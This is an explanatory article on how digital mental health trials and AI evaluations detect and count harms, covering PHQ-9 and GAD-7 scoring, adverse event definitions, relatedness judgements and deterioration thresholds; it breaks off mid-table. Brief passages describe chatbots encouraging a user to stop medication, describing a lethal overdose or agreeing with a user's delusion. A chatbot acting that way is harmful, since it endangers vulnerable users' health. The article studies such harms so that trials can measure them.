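# Harms in Digital Mental Health Trials and Their Lessons for AI Safety Evaluation

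## How trials of mental health apps and chatbots work

Digital mental health interventions are psychological treatments or support programmes that people use through an app, website, virtual reality headset or chatbot, with or without a human helper. Researchers usually test them in randomised trials, as they do drugs. Chance decides who gets the intervention, and some weeks later the researchers compare those who got it with those who did not. Such trials tend to measure benefit carefully, with established questionnaires and statistics planned in advance, but they handle harm much less consistently. Many published reports do not explain how anyone looked for harm, and many report none.

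The problem has become more pressing because some of these products now use a large language model to generate replies. Such a model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce new text. People also turn for emotional support to general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which were not built as treatments. Researchers check how these models behave mainly through evaluations, which use written or simulated conversations rather than patients. Evaluators face problems that trial researchers have worked on for longer, especially how to look for harm and how far to trust a count of zero harms.

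### The range of products

Digital mental health products differ in how much human help they include. *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health* (Hall, Gómez Bergin and Rennick-Egglestone, 2024) describes a range from apps people use entirely alone, through programmes in which a therapist sends encouraging messages, to live video therapy, where the technology does little more than connect therapist and client. VOS, a wellbeing app with a mood tracker, guided journaling, breathing exercises and meditations, is at the self-guided end. A 2024 trial, *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students*, compared two versions of an online course in cognitive behavioural therapy (which works on habits of thought and action), one with human guidance and one with computer guidance only.

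Chatbots add conversation. In a scripted chatbot, such as the early version of Woebot, developers write the replies beforehand and the software selects among them, so a reviewer can read every reply before a trial begins. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a 2025 review, reports that the first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot tested Woebot, and that college students who used it for two weeks showed a larger fall in depression scores than students who received only information.

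Nobody can do that with a language-model intervention, because it writes each reply afresh. Therabot, from Dartmouth College, is the best-known example to have gone through a randomised trial. Its developers trained it on material they prepared from established therapy practice, and it answers in open-ended text. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, described the difficulty in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025): "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back."

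*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, a commercial app, with ChatGPT. Both use a language model, but ChatMind's prompts steer the conversation through solution-focused brief therapy, a recognised method in which the user names a problem and works towards a small next step. ChatGPT has no such plan unless the user supplies one. The trial was a small pilot, so its steps are easy to follow.

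### From registration to the control group

A trial should begin with registration, a public entry that states what the researchers plan to do. This makes it harder for a trial with disappointing results to disappear. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) call registration before anyone joins a trial group a minimum best practice in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies the main reporting standard for randomised trials. The protocol is a fuller document that sets out in advance whom the trial will admit, what it will compare and what it will measure, so that readers can spot later changes. In one comparison that Hopewell and colleagues cite, 62% of 102 trials had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome between protocol and publication. Advance planning matters just as much for harm. If the protocol names no harm to look for, a reader of the final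 report cannot easily tell whether the researchers looked for harm and found none, or never looked.

Kuta and colleagues advertised on Instagram, by email and through notifications in the VOS app. They accepted adult native English speakers who were not in treatment for a psychiatric condition and had never used ChatMind. Excluding people in treatment was a reasonable precaution to reduce the risk of distress, but it means the trial provides little evidence about them. Online trials often rely on applicants to describe themselves accurately, and Hall and colleagues note that researchers frequently don't formally check applicants' identities.

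Researchers then assign participants to groups at random. The groups should therefore be similar on average, even in ways no one measured, so a later difference between them reflects either the intervention or chance. The staff who enrol people must not know which group comes next, or they could steer promising candidates towards the treatment. The final sample in the ChatMind trial had 44 people in the ChatMind group, 60 in the ChatGPT group and 43 in a control group. All participants knew which group they were in. A drug trial can hide the allocation with an identical-looking placebo, but a convincing dummy conversation is hard to imagine.

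The meaning of a trial's result depends on what the control group does. In the Therabot trial, reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and assigned 106 to the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list. The trial with university students used care as usual, which meant that the researchers told control participants about conventional services and strongly advised them to seek support. Kuta and colleagues used two comparison groups. One used ChatGPT, and the other only filled in questionnaires and was told not to use any chatbot for psychological help. Reviews that Hall and colleagues cite suggest that an intervention looks better against an inactive control than against an active one. The control group is at least as important for assessing harm, because people with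 depression sometimes get worse whatever they use. Ten bad events among chatbot users mean little unless we know how many occurred in the control group.

### The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7

The primary outcome is the measure that researchers choose as most important before the trial starts, and they usually use it to calculate how many participants they need. In mental health app trials, it is very often a symptom questionnaire. Kuta and colleagues used four questionnaires, two of which appear throughout this literature.

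The PHQ-9 measures depression with nine questions, one for each diagnostic symptom of the disorder (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, *The PHQ-9*, 2001). Respondents rate how often each symptom has been a problem over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. The ninth question is about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm.

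*A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) introduced the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire in the same format. Its seven questions cover symptoms such as uncontrollable worry and trouble relaxing. Scores range from 0 to 21, with thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 for mild, moderate and severe anxiety. Among 965 patients who were also interviewed by a mental health professional, 89% of those with generalised anxiety disorder scored 10 or higher. But only 29% of all the patients who scored that high had the disorder, because it was uncommon in the sample. Both questionnaires grade symptoms well, but a diagnosis still requires a clinician.

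Symptom questionnaires can miss harm because a total score can improve while one serious symptom gets worse. If a participant's answer to the ninth PHQ-9 question, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, rises from 0 to 3 while four other answers each fall by one point, the total drops by one and the trial records a slight improvement. Group averages hide even more. In the ChatMind trial, PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than in the control group, and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT. Those results could mean that everyone improved a little, or that most people improved a good deal while a few became much worse.

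Researchers choose the number of participants based on the size of the benefit they hope to see. Kuta and colleagues calculated that 16 people per group would give them at least an 80% chance of detecting a very large effect, a Cohen's *d* of 1.24 (the difference between groups divided by the usual spread of scores). Allowing for dropout, they set a minimum of 26. Hall and colleagues cite a pooled effect of only 0.33 for unsupervised depression programmes, which by a standard calculation would take roughly 145 people per group to detect. Even a trial of that size may be far too small to detect an uncommon harm. Hopewell and colleagues write that randomised trials usually have too few participants and too short a follow-up to estimate harms adequately.

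### Follow-up, dropout and the published report

Follow-up is the period over which researchers keep measuring participants. It lasted three weeks in the ChatMind trial and eight in the Therabot trial, while the student programme's team assessed participants again after six and twelve months. The results will not include harms that appear after follow-up ends, however good the questionnaires are.

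Many participants drop out within three weeks. Kuta and colleagues enrolled 185 people and had usable starting questionnaires from 147. According to the article's text, 92 of these completed the final survey, but its table of participants lists 76 dropouts, which would leave 71. The article does not explain the difference. On either count, the researchers did not know how more than a third of these participants felt at the end. They analysed participants in their randomly assigned groups, whether or not they finished (an intention-to-treat analysis). This is the right way to protect the comparison of average scores, but it cannot recover events that nobody recorded.

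Some participants who drop out may do so because something went wrong. Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2023) examined 23 trials in *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*. In trials that had reported no adverse events (unwanted events during a trial, whatever their cause), they found dropout reasons that looked like adverse events, including serious ones.

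The last step is the published report, often the only part that doctors and policymakers see. The 30-item CONSORT 2025 checklist includes items on how the researchers defined and assessed harms and which harms occurred in each group. Kuta and colleagues cover their results on harm in one sentence among the recruitment figures, writing that no safety incidents or adverse events "were reported during the study." The article does not describe anyone asking participants about such events, so it is unclear what would have had to happen for one to be reported.

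### Remote delivery and the missing observer

A therapist who meets a patient every week has many chances to notice trouble. The patient may miss an appointment, look exhausted, or give an odd answer that the therapist can ask about. A self-guided app offers few such chances. Gómez Bergin and colleagues point out that no staff member is there to help with difficult emotions or correct a misunderstanding of the material. Hall and colleagues add that participants in online trials seldom volunteer adverse events, even when the researchers provide a way to do so. A participant who is getting worse has to recognise the change, think it relevant to the trial and write to a stranger about it, probably at a time when writing to anyone is an effort.

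Automatic safeguards may well help the person in the conversation, but showing a participant a helpline message does not record the event for researchers. ChatMind's software looked for language about self-harm or suicide and directed users to national helplines. For the ChatGPT group, Kuta and colleagues relied on whatever safety systems ChatGPT already had. The Therabot team did more. They gave users a button for emergency and crisis lines, evaluated the conversations and stood ready to intervene. This is much safer for participants, but it means the trial tested a chatbot with a clinical team behind it, so its findings on harm may not apply to the same chatbot without the team.

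The lack of an observer even affects which questions researchers ask. Some use the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about suicidal thoughts. *A chatbot-based intervention with ELME to improve stress and health-related parameters*, a 2023 trial protocol, explains that without personal contact the researchers might not be able to respond adequately to participants who disclose such thoughts. *Digitally managing depression*, a fully remote trial from 2024, defends the shorter form by arguing that few people endorse the ninth question, so removing it hardly changes how the scale performs. That is a fair argument about measuring depression, but the scale's performance seems to be the wrong measure of harm, because the omitted question is the only one on the form that addresses suicide directly. *Why can't we talk about suicide?*, a 2025 commentary, accuses some researchers of dropping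 the question to avoid responsibility for the people who answer yes.

Other teams keep the question about suicidal thoughts and have someone act on the answer. Under the protocol of *Cognitive Behavioral Immersion for Depression* (2025), participants who score 2 or more on the ninth question see crisis resources and a more detailed suicide-risk questionnaire, and staff contact anyone at high risk. *Suicide risk and REDCap* (2026) describes two trials in which answers above a threshold sent an alert to licensed clinicians, who then tried to reach the participant. These alerts tell staff only about suicide risk. The protocol for *Structured Online Support to Inform and Assist Antidepressant Deprescribing in Primary Care* (2026), a trial of an online tool for people coming off antidepressants, includes a response to worrying answers about suicidal thoughts, but acknowledges that the team is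 unlikely to record other adverse events systematically unless participants report them.

Regular human contact can reveal more adverse events. Gómez Bergin and colleagues describe a trial of EMPOWER, a smartphone system for preventing relapse in schizophrenia, in which a peer support worker telephoned participants every fortnight. The researchers recorded 13 adverse events related to the app, one of them serious. Contact alone is probably not enough, because someone also has to ask about adverse events and record the answers. Among the 23 trials in the review, those with direct human support were more likely to mention adverse events than those with remote support, but did not report more of them.

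Everyday use of a general assistant has even less of this structure, since there is no starting questionnaire and no set date for checking how the user is doing. In a model evaluation, researchers can keep everything the model writes, but there is no patient whose condition could improve or worsen. Someone may report finding no harm in any of these settings, but how much that finding means depends on what was recorded.

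## What counts as a harm

Two research teams could follow the same participants for the same eight weeks and report very different amounts of harm because they count different things. One might count only deaths and hospital admissions, while the other also counts headaches, arguments with a partner and app crashes.

Harm is the broadest term. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela et al., 2023), the standard for reporting harms in randomised trials, defines harms as all the possible adverse consequences of an intervention, the direct opposite of its benefits. This definition implies that the intervention caused the harm, which researchers can rarely see in a single participant. They see events and scores, and must then work out which ones the intervention caused. The table separates harm from the terms that people most often confuse with it, with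 examples from an imaginary trial of a chatbot for depression.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An adverse consequence of the intervention | The chatbot encourages a user to stop her medication, and she relapses |
| Adverse event | An untoward occurrence during the trial, whatever its cause | A user breaks his wrist playing football |
| Serious adverse event | An adverse event that involves death, danger to life, hospital admission, disability or a comparable outcome | A user goes into hospital with pneumonia |
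| Negative effect of therapy | An unwanted effect of a psychological treatment, medical or not | A user dwells on her problems more because the chatbot keeps asking about them |
| Deterioration | A worsening on a symptom scale that exceeds a stated threshold | A PHQ-9 score rises from 9 to 16 |
| Non-response | Too little improvement to meet the trial's definition of a response | A PHQ-9 score falls from 14 to 13 |
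| Technical fault | A failure of the software to work as its developers intended | The app freezes and loses a diary entry |

People can get worse without treatment, so deterioration during a trial is not always a harm of the treatment. *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy* (Matsumoto, Hamatani and colleagues, 2026) compared a self-help book and an online programme with a waiting list among Japanese students who felt anxious about eye contact and being watched. Three months after the programme, deterioration was 10.9 percentage points less common with the book than on the waiting list, though the difference may have been due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 21.9). Counting deterioration only among the book's readers would not have shown that the book may have protected some of them.

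Non-response usually leaves a person no worse than before, though it can waste their time and delay a treatment that might have worked. But drug regulators treat a drug's lack of efficacy as a significant hazard if the disease is life-threatening, and severe depression with suicidal thoughts seems to qualify.

### Definitions made for drugs

The regulators' definitions are part of Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for running trials of medicines. The FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), the American edition of a guideline shared with Europe and Japan, limits adverse events to "any untoward medical occurrence" in a person who receives a drug. It defines an adverse drug reaction as a harmful and unintended response that there is at least a reasonable possibility the drug caused.

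An event is serious if it results in death, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or is a birth defect. Doctors may also class other important medical events as serious if they endanger the patient or need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. FDA (2025) announced the final version of E6(R3), the current Good Clinical Practice standard, in September 2025. The Global Health Training Centre's *ICH GCP R3 glossary* still lists the same five outcomes.

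The seriousness of an event depends on what happens to the patient, not on how intense the event is, which is its severity. A severe headache is usually not serious. A panic attack can be terrifying and meet none of the criteria for seriousness, while an overnight hospital admission for mild symptoms meets one even if it was only a precaution. An event is "life-threatening" only if the patient was in danger of dying at the time. If a chatbot describes a lethal overdose to someone who then closes the app and goes to bed, no life-threatening event has occurred.

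Events are also classified as expected or unexpected. An event is expected if its nature and severity match what the product's official documents already describe. It isn't enough that someone could have predicted it from how the drug works. Regulators want reports of serious, unexpected reactions within seven days if they are fatal or life-threatening and within 15 days otherwise. A chatbot may have no such document to compare events with. The FDA guideline allows separate documents for different formulations of a drug, since their harms may differ, and a major update to a language model arguably should have its own document for the same reason.

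The drug definitions fit talking treatments badly in several ways. The word "medical" is one problem. If someone leaves a marriage after weeks of discussing it with a chatbot, the decision may be very good or very bad for them, but it is not a medical event. The criteria for seriousness are also too narrow, because a person who comes away so disillusioned that they refuse all later help might have suffered a grave harm without meeting any of them.

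If an app persuades someone in a suicidal crisis to go to hospital, the admission counts as a serious adverse event, even though it may have saved the person's life. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* (Machleid, Michnevich et al., 2026) reviewed studies in which patients tracked their symptoms digitally. One study treated hospital admission as an adverse effect, while several others used it as an outcome to judge whether the intervention worked.

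Adverse events are also easier to recognise in many drug trials. A rash stands out in someone taking a tablet for high blood pressure, but when someone with depression feels hopeless, a harm from the treatment can look identical to a bad week of the illness.

### The trouble with "safe"

Many trial reports conclude that an intervention was effective and safe. Junqueira and colleagues advise against "safe" and "safety" because readers may take them to mean that the intervention causes no harm. The researchers may only have judged that the benefits outweighed the harms under the conditions of the trial. Junqueira and colleagues also advise against "side effect". The term does not identify the effect as harmful, it implies a link to the way the treatment works, and the patient representatives who helped write the standard felt that it played down harms. In 1995, the FDA guideline had already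 recommended dropping the term because people also used it for welcome effects.

A trial of an alcohol app gives this advice a fair test. So, Nouso and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy and safety of a digital therapeutic for alcohol dependence*, randomised 283 Japanese adults to counselling with a therapeutic app, ALM-003, or to counselling with a simple drinking diary. Besides the word in the title, the article concludes that the app has a favourable "safety profile". The results behind that phrase are more informative:

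- Adverse events affected 46 people (32.9%) in the ALM-003 group and 48 (33.6%) in the control group, and the researchers considered none of them related to the apps.
- Two events were serious, a case of pneumonia and a ruptured tendon, both in the ALM-003 group.
- Temporary app malfunctions affected 24 people (17.1%) in the ALM-003 group and four (2.8%) in the control group. According to the article, none increased the risk to health.

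The article describes only the two serious events, so readers cannot tell whether any of the other events were psychological. The trial also excluded anyone who reported even occasional suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9. The term "safety profile" conveys none of this, so the advice seems right in this case.

The advice to avoid "safety" and "side effect" works best as a rule for stating findings and is less convincing as a ban on the words everywhere. "Safety monitoring" names an activity without making a claim about the result. Most participants know what a side effect is, but a question about "adverse events" would probably puzzle many of them. The rule for findings matters especially for language models, because AI researchers often use "safety" to describe how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses to give instructions for self-harm. A model can do well on such a test without anyone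 having measured a user's health.

### Distress, colds, crashes and guilt

Junqueira and colleagues also discourage the phrase "unintended events", arguing that all harms are unintended by definition. Exposure exercises, in which people deliberately face something they fear, complicate this. Both interventions that Matsumoto and colleagues tested included such exercises by the third week. A student who practises holding eye contact will probably feel anxious, and that anxiety is part of the exercise. If researchers counted every anxious moment as a harm, the treatment would look more harmful the more faithfully people followed it.

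A blanket exemption would be worse, though, because a panic attack that keeps a student away from lectures for a week may also begin as ordinary exposure distress. A sensible protocol would define in advance which distress to record, such as distress that lasts beyond the next day, makes someone abandon the treatment, or comes with thoughts of self-harm. Milder distress is still a drawback, and people should hear about it before they agree to take part.

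The same trial lists fever and the common cold as adverse events, which is correct under the drug definition, though it seems odd for a self-help book. Fever affected five students on the waiting list, five with the book and one with the online programme. In the same order, the figures were four, three and two for colds, and three, four and two for passing depressive symptoms. That makes 12 reports on the waiting list, 12 with the book and only five with the online programme, in groups of about 80.

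In a trial of an online course for social anxiety, the online group reported fewer fevers than the waiting list, although there is no reason to think the course prevents fever. The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference, but some of the online group may have stopped reporting symptoms to the researchers. The trial relied on participants' own reports, and at the end of the programme 30% of the online group had no data for the main outcome, compared with 7.5% of the waiting list. If some participants did stop reporting, the online group's low count of depressive symptoms is as doubtful as its low count of fevers.

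In a more troubling case, the researchers removed one person on the waiting list after discovering past suicide attempts and current suicidal thoughts. They treated this as a breach of the entry criteria because the trial excluded people with a history of suicide attempts. The article's section on adverse events mentions only "an undisclosed pre-existing condition", and the details appear only in the account of participant flow.

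App malfunctions happen to software rather than people, and researchers disagree about whether to count them as harms. Machleid and colleagues include technical malfunctions among the adverse effects in their review. *Early Life Intervention in Paediatrics Supported by E-Health (ELIPSE)* (Koch, Wyssen and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for two trials of a coaching app for parents, has the app's developers document malfunctions separately. ALM-003 had about six times the malfunction rate of the drinking diary, but it also had many more features that could fail.

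It seems better to record software faults separately from harms, provided that someone checks whether each fault affected anyone. The check matters because a freeze that is a nuisance in a drinking diary could be fatal in a crisis button. Even a complete fault log would miss much of what can go wrong with a language model, which can agree with a user's delusion while the software runs normally.

Guilt over missed symptom tracking is at the mild end of the range of harms. Machleid and colleagues list it among the indirect negative effects of tracking, along with boredom and the strain of constantly confronting one's illness. It is hardly a medical occurrence, and most people who ignore a reminder get over it. But guilt is also a symptom of depression, and the PHQ-9 includes an item on feeling like a failure, so a little extra guilt could raise a participant's score without anyone recognising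 the cause. If the participant then avoids the app, the researchers may record only poor adherence. "Negative effect of therapy" is the right term for this guilt, and developers could reduce it by changing the reminders.

### Dependence and the 22 types of chatbot harm

Growing dependence on a chatbot is the hardest case because it can look like success. A participant who opens the chatbot every evening improves the trial's engagement figures. But the FDA guideline lists drug dependency among the events that doctors should usually treat as serious. If chatbot dependence were comparable, every case would need urgent attention.

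The evidence doesn't yet justify counting dependence on chatbots as a harm. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026) found 36 articles on dependence. Many of the questionnaires in these studies were adapted from scales for smartphone or social media addiction, and Diel and colleagues consider the measures insufficiently validated. Some also mix emotional attachment with practical reliance. In one survey, 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence, a category so broad that it probably includes a good deal of ordinary use.

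It is also uncertain whether dependence on a chatbot causes poor mental health or results from it. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Diel and colleagues add that some users benefit from their bond with a chatbot. Hours of use alone are therefore weak evidence of harm. Researchers would learn more by asking whether the chatbot is displacing sleep, friends or treatment, and what happens when it is no longer available. After the companion chatbot Soulmate shut down, some of the 58 users researchers interviewed compared the loss to a death. Trials can be used to study the effects of losing a chatbot because access often ends on a known date. Koch and colleagues plan to record stress when parents lose access to their coach.

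The full review covers 119 articles. Besides those on dependence, 32 were general conceptual pieces, 29 examined chatbots for mental health support, 15 dealt with overreliance on chatbots for thinking, and seven concerned "AI psychosis", the possible link between chatbot use and delusions. Diel and colleagues also list 22 types of risk and harm, but these come only from the conceptual pieces, which include editorials and narrative reviews, so the list reflects what experts worry about. Data security and privacy came up most often, in 13 articles, followed by bias and hallucinations (false information that a model produces), with 12 each. Other worries appeared only once, such as "chatbot oversupply", the idea that too much choice could overwhelm users.

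Many of the 22 types are not harms in the CONSORT sense. A suicidal crisis is a harm to a person, but a hallucination is a fault in a reply, and weak regulation is a condition in which faults may go uncorrected. Diel and colleagues acknowledge this, describing chatbot failures and structural problems as factors that may enable harm. The distinction affects how harms are counted. If a chatbot gives false information about a medicine and the user ignores it, the chatbot has failed but the user has not been harmed. If the user stops taking the medicine and relapses, there is both a failure and a harm.

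Most of the research on mental health support can detect inappropriate replies but not whether they harm users. In 18 of those 29 articles, researchers tested chatbots on written cases or benchmarks. Diel and colleagues conclude that the causal link between inappropriate replies and users' mental health has not been studied. How much harm these replies do is therefore unknown, which is a reason to measure it rather than assume it is small.

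### A narrow or a broad list

Researchers who plan a trial have to decide how many of these things to count. A narrow list might contain deaths, suicide attempts, hospital admissions and deterioration on a named scale. Such a list makes trials easier to compare, because different teams can apply the same definitions and reviewers can combine their results. Broad definitions leave more to judgement. When Diel and colleagues' raters decided which articles to include, their agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, mainly because they were unsure how much harm an article had to describe. Trial staff could easily have the same trouble deciding which of their participants' experiences count as harms.

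A broad list can also hide important harms. About a third of each group in the alcohol-app trial had an adverse event. If the app had upset a few people, they would be hard to notice in a total of 46.

The case for a broad list is that the narrow one misses much of the harm a talking treatment might plausibly cause. A trial that counted only hospital admissions, for example, would not detect that participants quarrelled more with their families or became preoccupied with their symptoms. Koch and colleagues plan to record conflict between parent and child, distress from self-observation, upset at the coach's messages, fixation on health and breaches of privacy, among other harms.

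Defenders of the narrow list can correctly reply that some of those events have no counterpart in the control group, whose members receive no messages from a coach, and that comparing more items makes it more likely that one will differ by luck. These are reasons to interpret the results cautiously, but an upsetting message is still upsetting even if the control group could not receive it. Researchers can also reduce burial, which is largely a problem of presentation, by reporting each type of event separately for each group.

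The strongest argument for a broad definition of harm is that a short list requires knowing which harms to expect, and researchers have only brief experience with language-model interventions. If they record only the harms on the list, and add a harm only after good evidence of it exists, that evidence may never appear.

Drug researchers have a partial solution in the "adverse event of special interest", which the Global Health Network's *GHN PV Glossary* (2016) defines as a noteworthy event for a particular product or class of products that a sponsor may wish to monitor carefully. For a chatbot, these might include new suicidal thoughts, stronger delusions and withdrawal from other people. Researchers could ask everyone in both groups about these events and add an open question for anything else. Junqueira and colleagues regard unprompted reports as a useful complement to systematic questions,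 especially for detecting unforeseen harms.

AI evaluators have begun to write their own short lists of harms. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests language models as counsellors, uses seven categories of harm. It also classifies the model's role in causing the harm, because harm can build up over a long conversation. Such categories could help a trial team decide which harms to ask about, but the team would still have to ask the participants.

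More questions burden people who may already be struggling. Machleid and colleagues found that response rates were lower with more prompts per day, but not with more questions per prompt, so it may be better to ask a few extra questions at each assessment than to contact participants more often.

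## Judging whether the intervention caused the harm

Suppose a woman with long-standing depression is admitted to hospital in the fifth week of a chatbot trial. Her admission is an adverse event, but the chatbot did not necessarily cause it. Someone can study her case and judge whether the chatbot contributed to the admission, which is called a relatedness judgement. Alternatively, the researchers can count the admissions in each randomised group and see whether the chatbot group had more. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same trial.

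### Judging a single case

In drug trials, the doctor responsible for the patient usually judges whether an adverse event is related to the treatment. The doctor considers whether the event followed the treatment at a plausible interval, whether the patient had similar trouble before, and whether an illness or another treatment could explain it. *Protocol for a randomized, double blind, placebo controlled, crossover trial of Melatonin* sets out a typical scale. An event is "unlikely" to be related if there is little evidence of a link, for example because the timing is wrong, and something else could reasonably explain it. It is "possible" if the timing fits but other factors may have contributed, "probable" if other factors are unlikely to have contributed, and "definitely" related if the doctor can rule them out. The doctor can also choose "unrelated" or "not assessable".

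In the woman's case, the timing is consistent with the intervention having caused the harm. But she had been in hospital twice before the trial, and her husband moved out in week four. One doctor might reasonably rate the link "possible" and another "unlikely", and that difference can change how the event is classified. *Hydroxyurea*, the protocol of a trial in sickle cell disease, counts a "possible" event as a reaction to the drug but an "unlikely" one only as an adverse event.

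Assessors in app studies often have little information about what caused an event. *Using Postmarket Surveillance to Assess Safety-Related Events in a Digital Rehabilitation App* examined messages from users of Kaia, an app for back pain. One user mentioned having surgery, and the assessors rated it "possibly related" to the app without knowing what kind of surgery it was. The surgery may have been for the back pain that led the person to use the app. "Not assessable" would have been a more accurate rating.

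Junqueira and colleagues advise against the term "attributed events" in trial reports. Causes are difficult to determine, researchers apply their methods inconsistently, and assessors who know which group a participant was in may be biased. A researcher who believes in an app can sincerely attribute every relapse to the illness. An independent committee that does not know participants' groups would reduce this bias. In a chatbot trial, however, the best evidence about a case is the conversation transcript, and anyone who reads it will know that the participant was in the chatbot group.

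The experts consulted on the CONSORT harms standard could not agree whether to include an item on how harms are attributed to the intervention. Under the final guidance, researchers who judge whether an event was related to the intervention should explain who made that judgement and how, and should report every event, including those they considered unrelated.

Reporting every event matters because researchers can otherwise leave out events they judge unrelated to the intervention. Matsumoto and colleagues write that there were no serious adverse events "related to the study interventions", so readers cannot tell from that sentence whether there were serious events the researchers considered unrelated.

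Kerber, Beintner and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, randomised 1,045 adults in Germany to usual care alone or usual care plus MindDoc, a self-guided app that tracks symptoms and offers courses and exercises. Among those who answered after six months, 20.4% of the app group and 17.9% of the control group reported inpatient treatment. Hospital admission is one of the standard criteria for a serious adverse event, yet the article states that no serious adverse event required a report to the ethics board. Some people may have been reporting earlier stays, since 22.4% of participants had received inpatient treatment before the trial, but the article does not clarify this.

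Single-case judgements can also blame a treatment wrongly. *Rapid overview of systematic reviews of nocebo effects* found that almost half of the people taking placebos in clinical trials have adverse events that are attributed to the drug, and that one in 20 drop out because they cannot tolerate the placebo. Untreated groups had fewer such events, which suggests a nocebo effect, in which expecting harm brings on symptoms. A doctor who judged these patients one at a time would see that the symptoms began after treatment started, and would often find no other explanation.

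Researchers still need to judge relatedness while a trial is running, because they cannot wait for the final comparison before deciding whether to withdraw a chatbot from someone in crisis. Individual accounts can also suggest how a harm comes about. In *USleep*, a trial of audio features in a sleep app, one participant reported relying on the app to fall asleep when it wasn't necessary, and another reported waking up thinking about what they had heard. Researchers cannot reliably estimate how common a harm is from such reports, but they can use them to decide what to ask everyone in the next trial.

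### Comparing rates between randomised groups

In a randomised trial, researchers can estimate harm by counting how many more events occur in the intervention group than in the control group, so nobody has to decide which events the intervention caused.

The review *Digital Therapeutics for People with Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* includes a trial of SlowMo, a digitally supported therapy for people with psychosis. The SlowMo group had 25 serious adverse events, and the group that received usual care only had 26. Assessors judged that one of the events in the usual-care group was definitely related to taking part in the trial. Long interviews about distressing experiences can upset people in either group, so comparing the groups' rates largely cancels out that kind of harm.

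The two methods work best together. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* describes a trial of BDD-NET, an online treatment for body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are preoccupied with supposed flaws in their appearance. Early in the trial, 15 people (32%) in the BDD-NET group and six (13%) in a supportive therapy group had mild adverse events such as increased anxiety. The difference suggests that BDD-NET caused the events in about nine of the 15 people, but it doesn't show which nine. Participants' accounts point to a likely mechanism. Two people had trouble sleeping because of anxiety attributed to the exposure exercises. After three months, the problems had passed for everyone except four people in the BDD-NET group.

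Expectations can also affect comparisons of adverse event rates. *Participant's treatment guesses and adverse events in back pain trials* examined 45 trials and found that the more the groups differed in their guesses about which treatment they were getting, the more their adverse event rates tended to differ. The correlation was modest (0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.55), and causation could run in either direction, because someone with side effects may infer that they got the real drug. Participants in app trials know which group they are in, so app users can blame the app for a bad week in a way that people on a waiting list cannot.

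Small numbers also make it hard to judge causation. In the sleep-app trial, five people (4.71%) who used one of the audio features got clearly worse, compared with one person (1.02%) in the control group. The difference is worth following up, but it could easily be due to chance.

### When a higher score counts as deterioration

To compare deterioration between groups, researchers need a rule for deciding who has got worse. Questionnaire scores vary a little even when a person's condition stays the same, so a rise of one or two points may mean nothing. The most common rule uses the reliable change index, which Jacobson and Truax introduced in 1991. It sets the threshold at the point where measurement error alone becomes an unlikely explanation:

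threshold = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation, or spread, of participants' scores at the start of the trial. The reliability, r, measures how consistently the questionnaire gives the same result for an unchanged person, where 1 is perfect consistency. Multiplying SD by √(1 − r) gives the typical error in one score. The √2 accounts for error in both the earlier and later scores, and 1.96 sets limits that would contain 95% of the changes due to error alone.

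With an SD of 5 and a reliability of 0.84, the value usually given for the PHQ-9, the error in one score is 5 × 0.4 = 2 points. Multiplying this by √2 and then by 1.96 gives a threshold of about 5.5 points. PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so a score must rise by at least 6 points to count as deterioration.

Even a harmless programme would have a deterioration rate above zero under this rule, because about 2.5% of people whose condition had not changed would cross the threshold through measurement error. The rule also cannot detect deterioration in the most severely depressed participants, because the PHQ-9 stops at 27 and someone who starts at 22 cannot rise by 6 points.

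The threshold also depends on the sample. Kerber and colleagues excluded people with severe symptoms, which reduced the SD of PHQ-9 scores to 3.7. The same formula would give a threshold of 4.1 points there, so a rise of 5 would count as deterioration. They instead based their threshold on the smallest change that earlier studies had found clinically important. Other teams use a percentage increase. Published deterioration rates are therefore a bad way to rank products, although a comparison within one trial is fair as long as both groups have the same threshold.

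### Does less deterioration mean no harm?

The largest body of evidence on this question concerns online courses that people work through without professional help. Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, pooled the individual records of 3,805 adults with depressive symptoms from 13 randomised trials. They measured deterioration 6 to 16 weeks after randomisation.

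| | Self-guided programme | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant deterioration (reliable change index) | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Any worsening (at least one point) | 26.2% | 35.3% |
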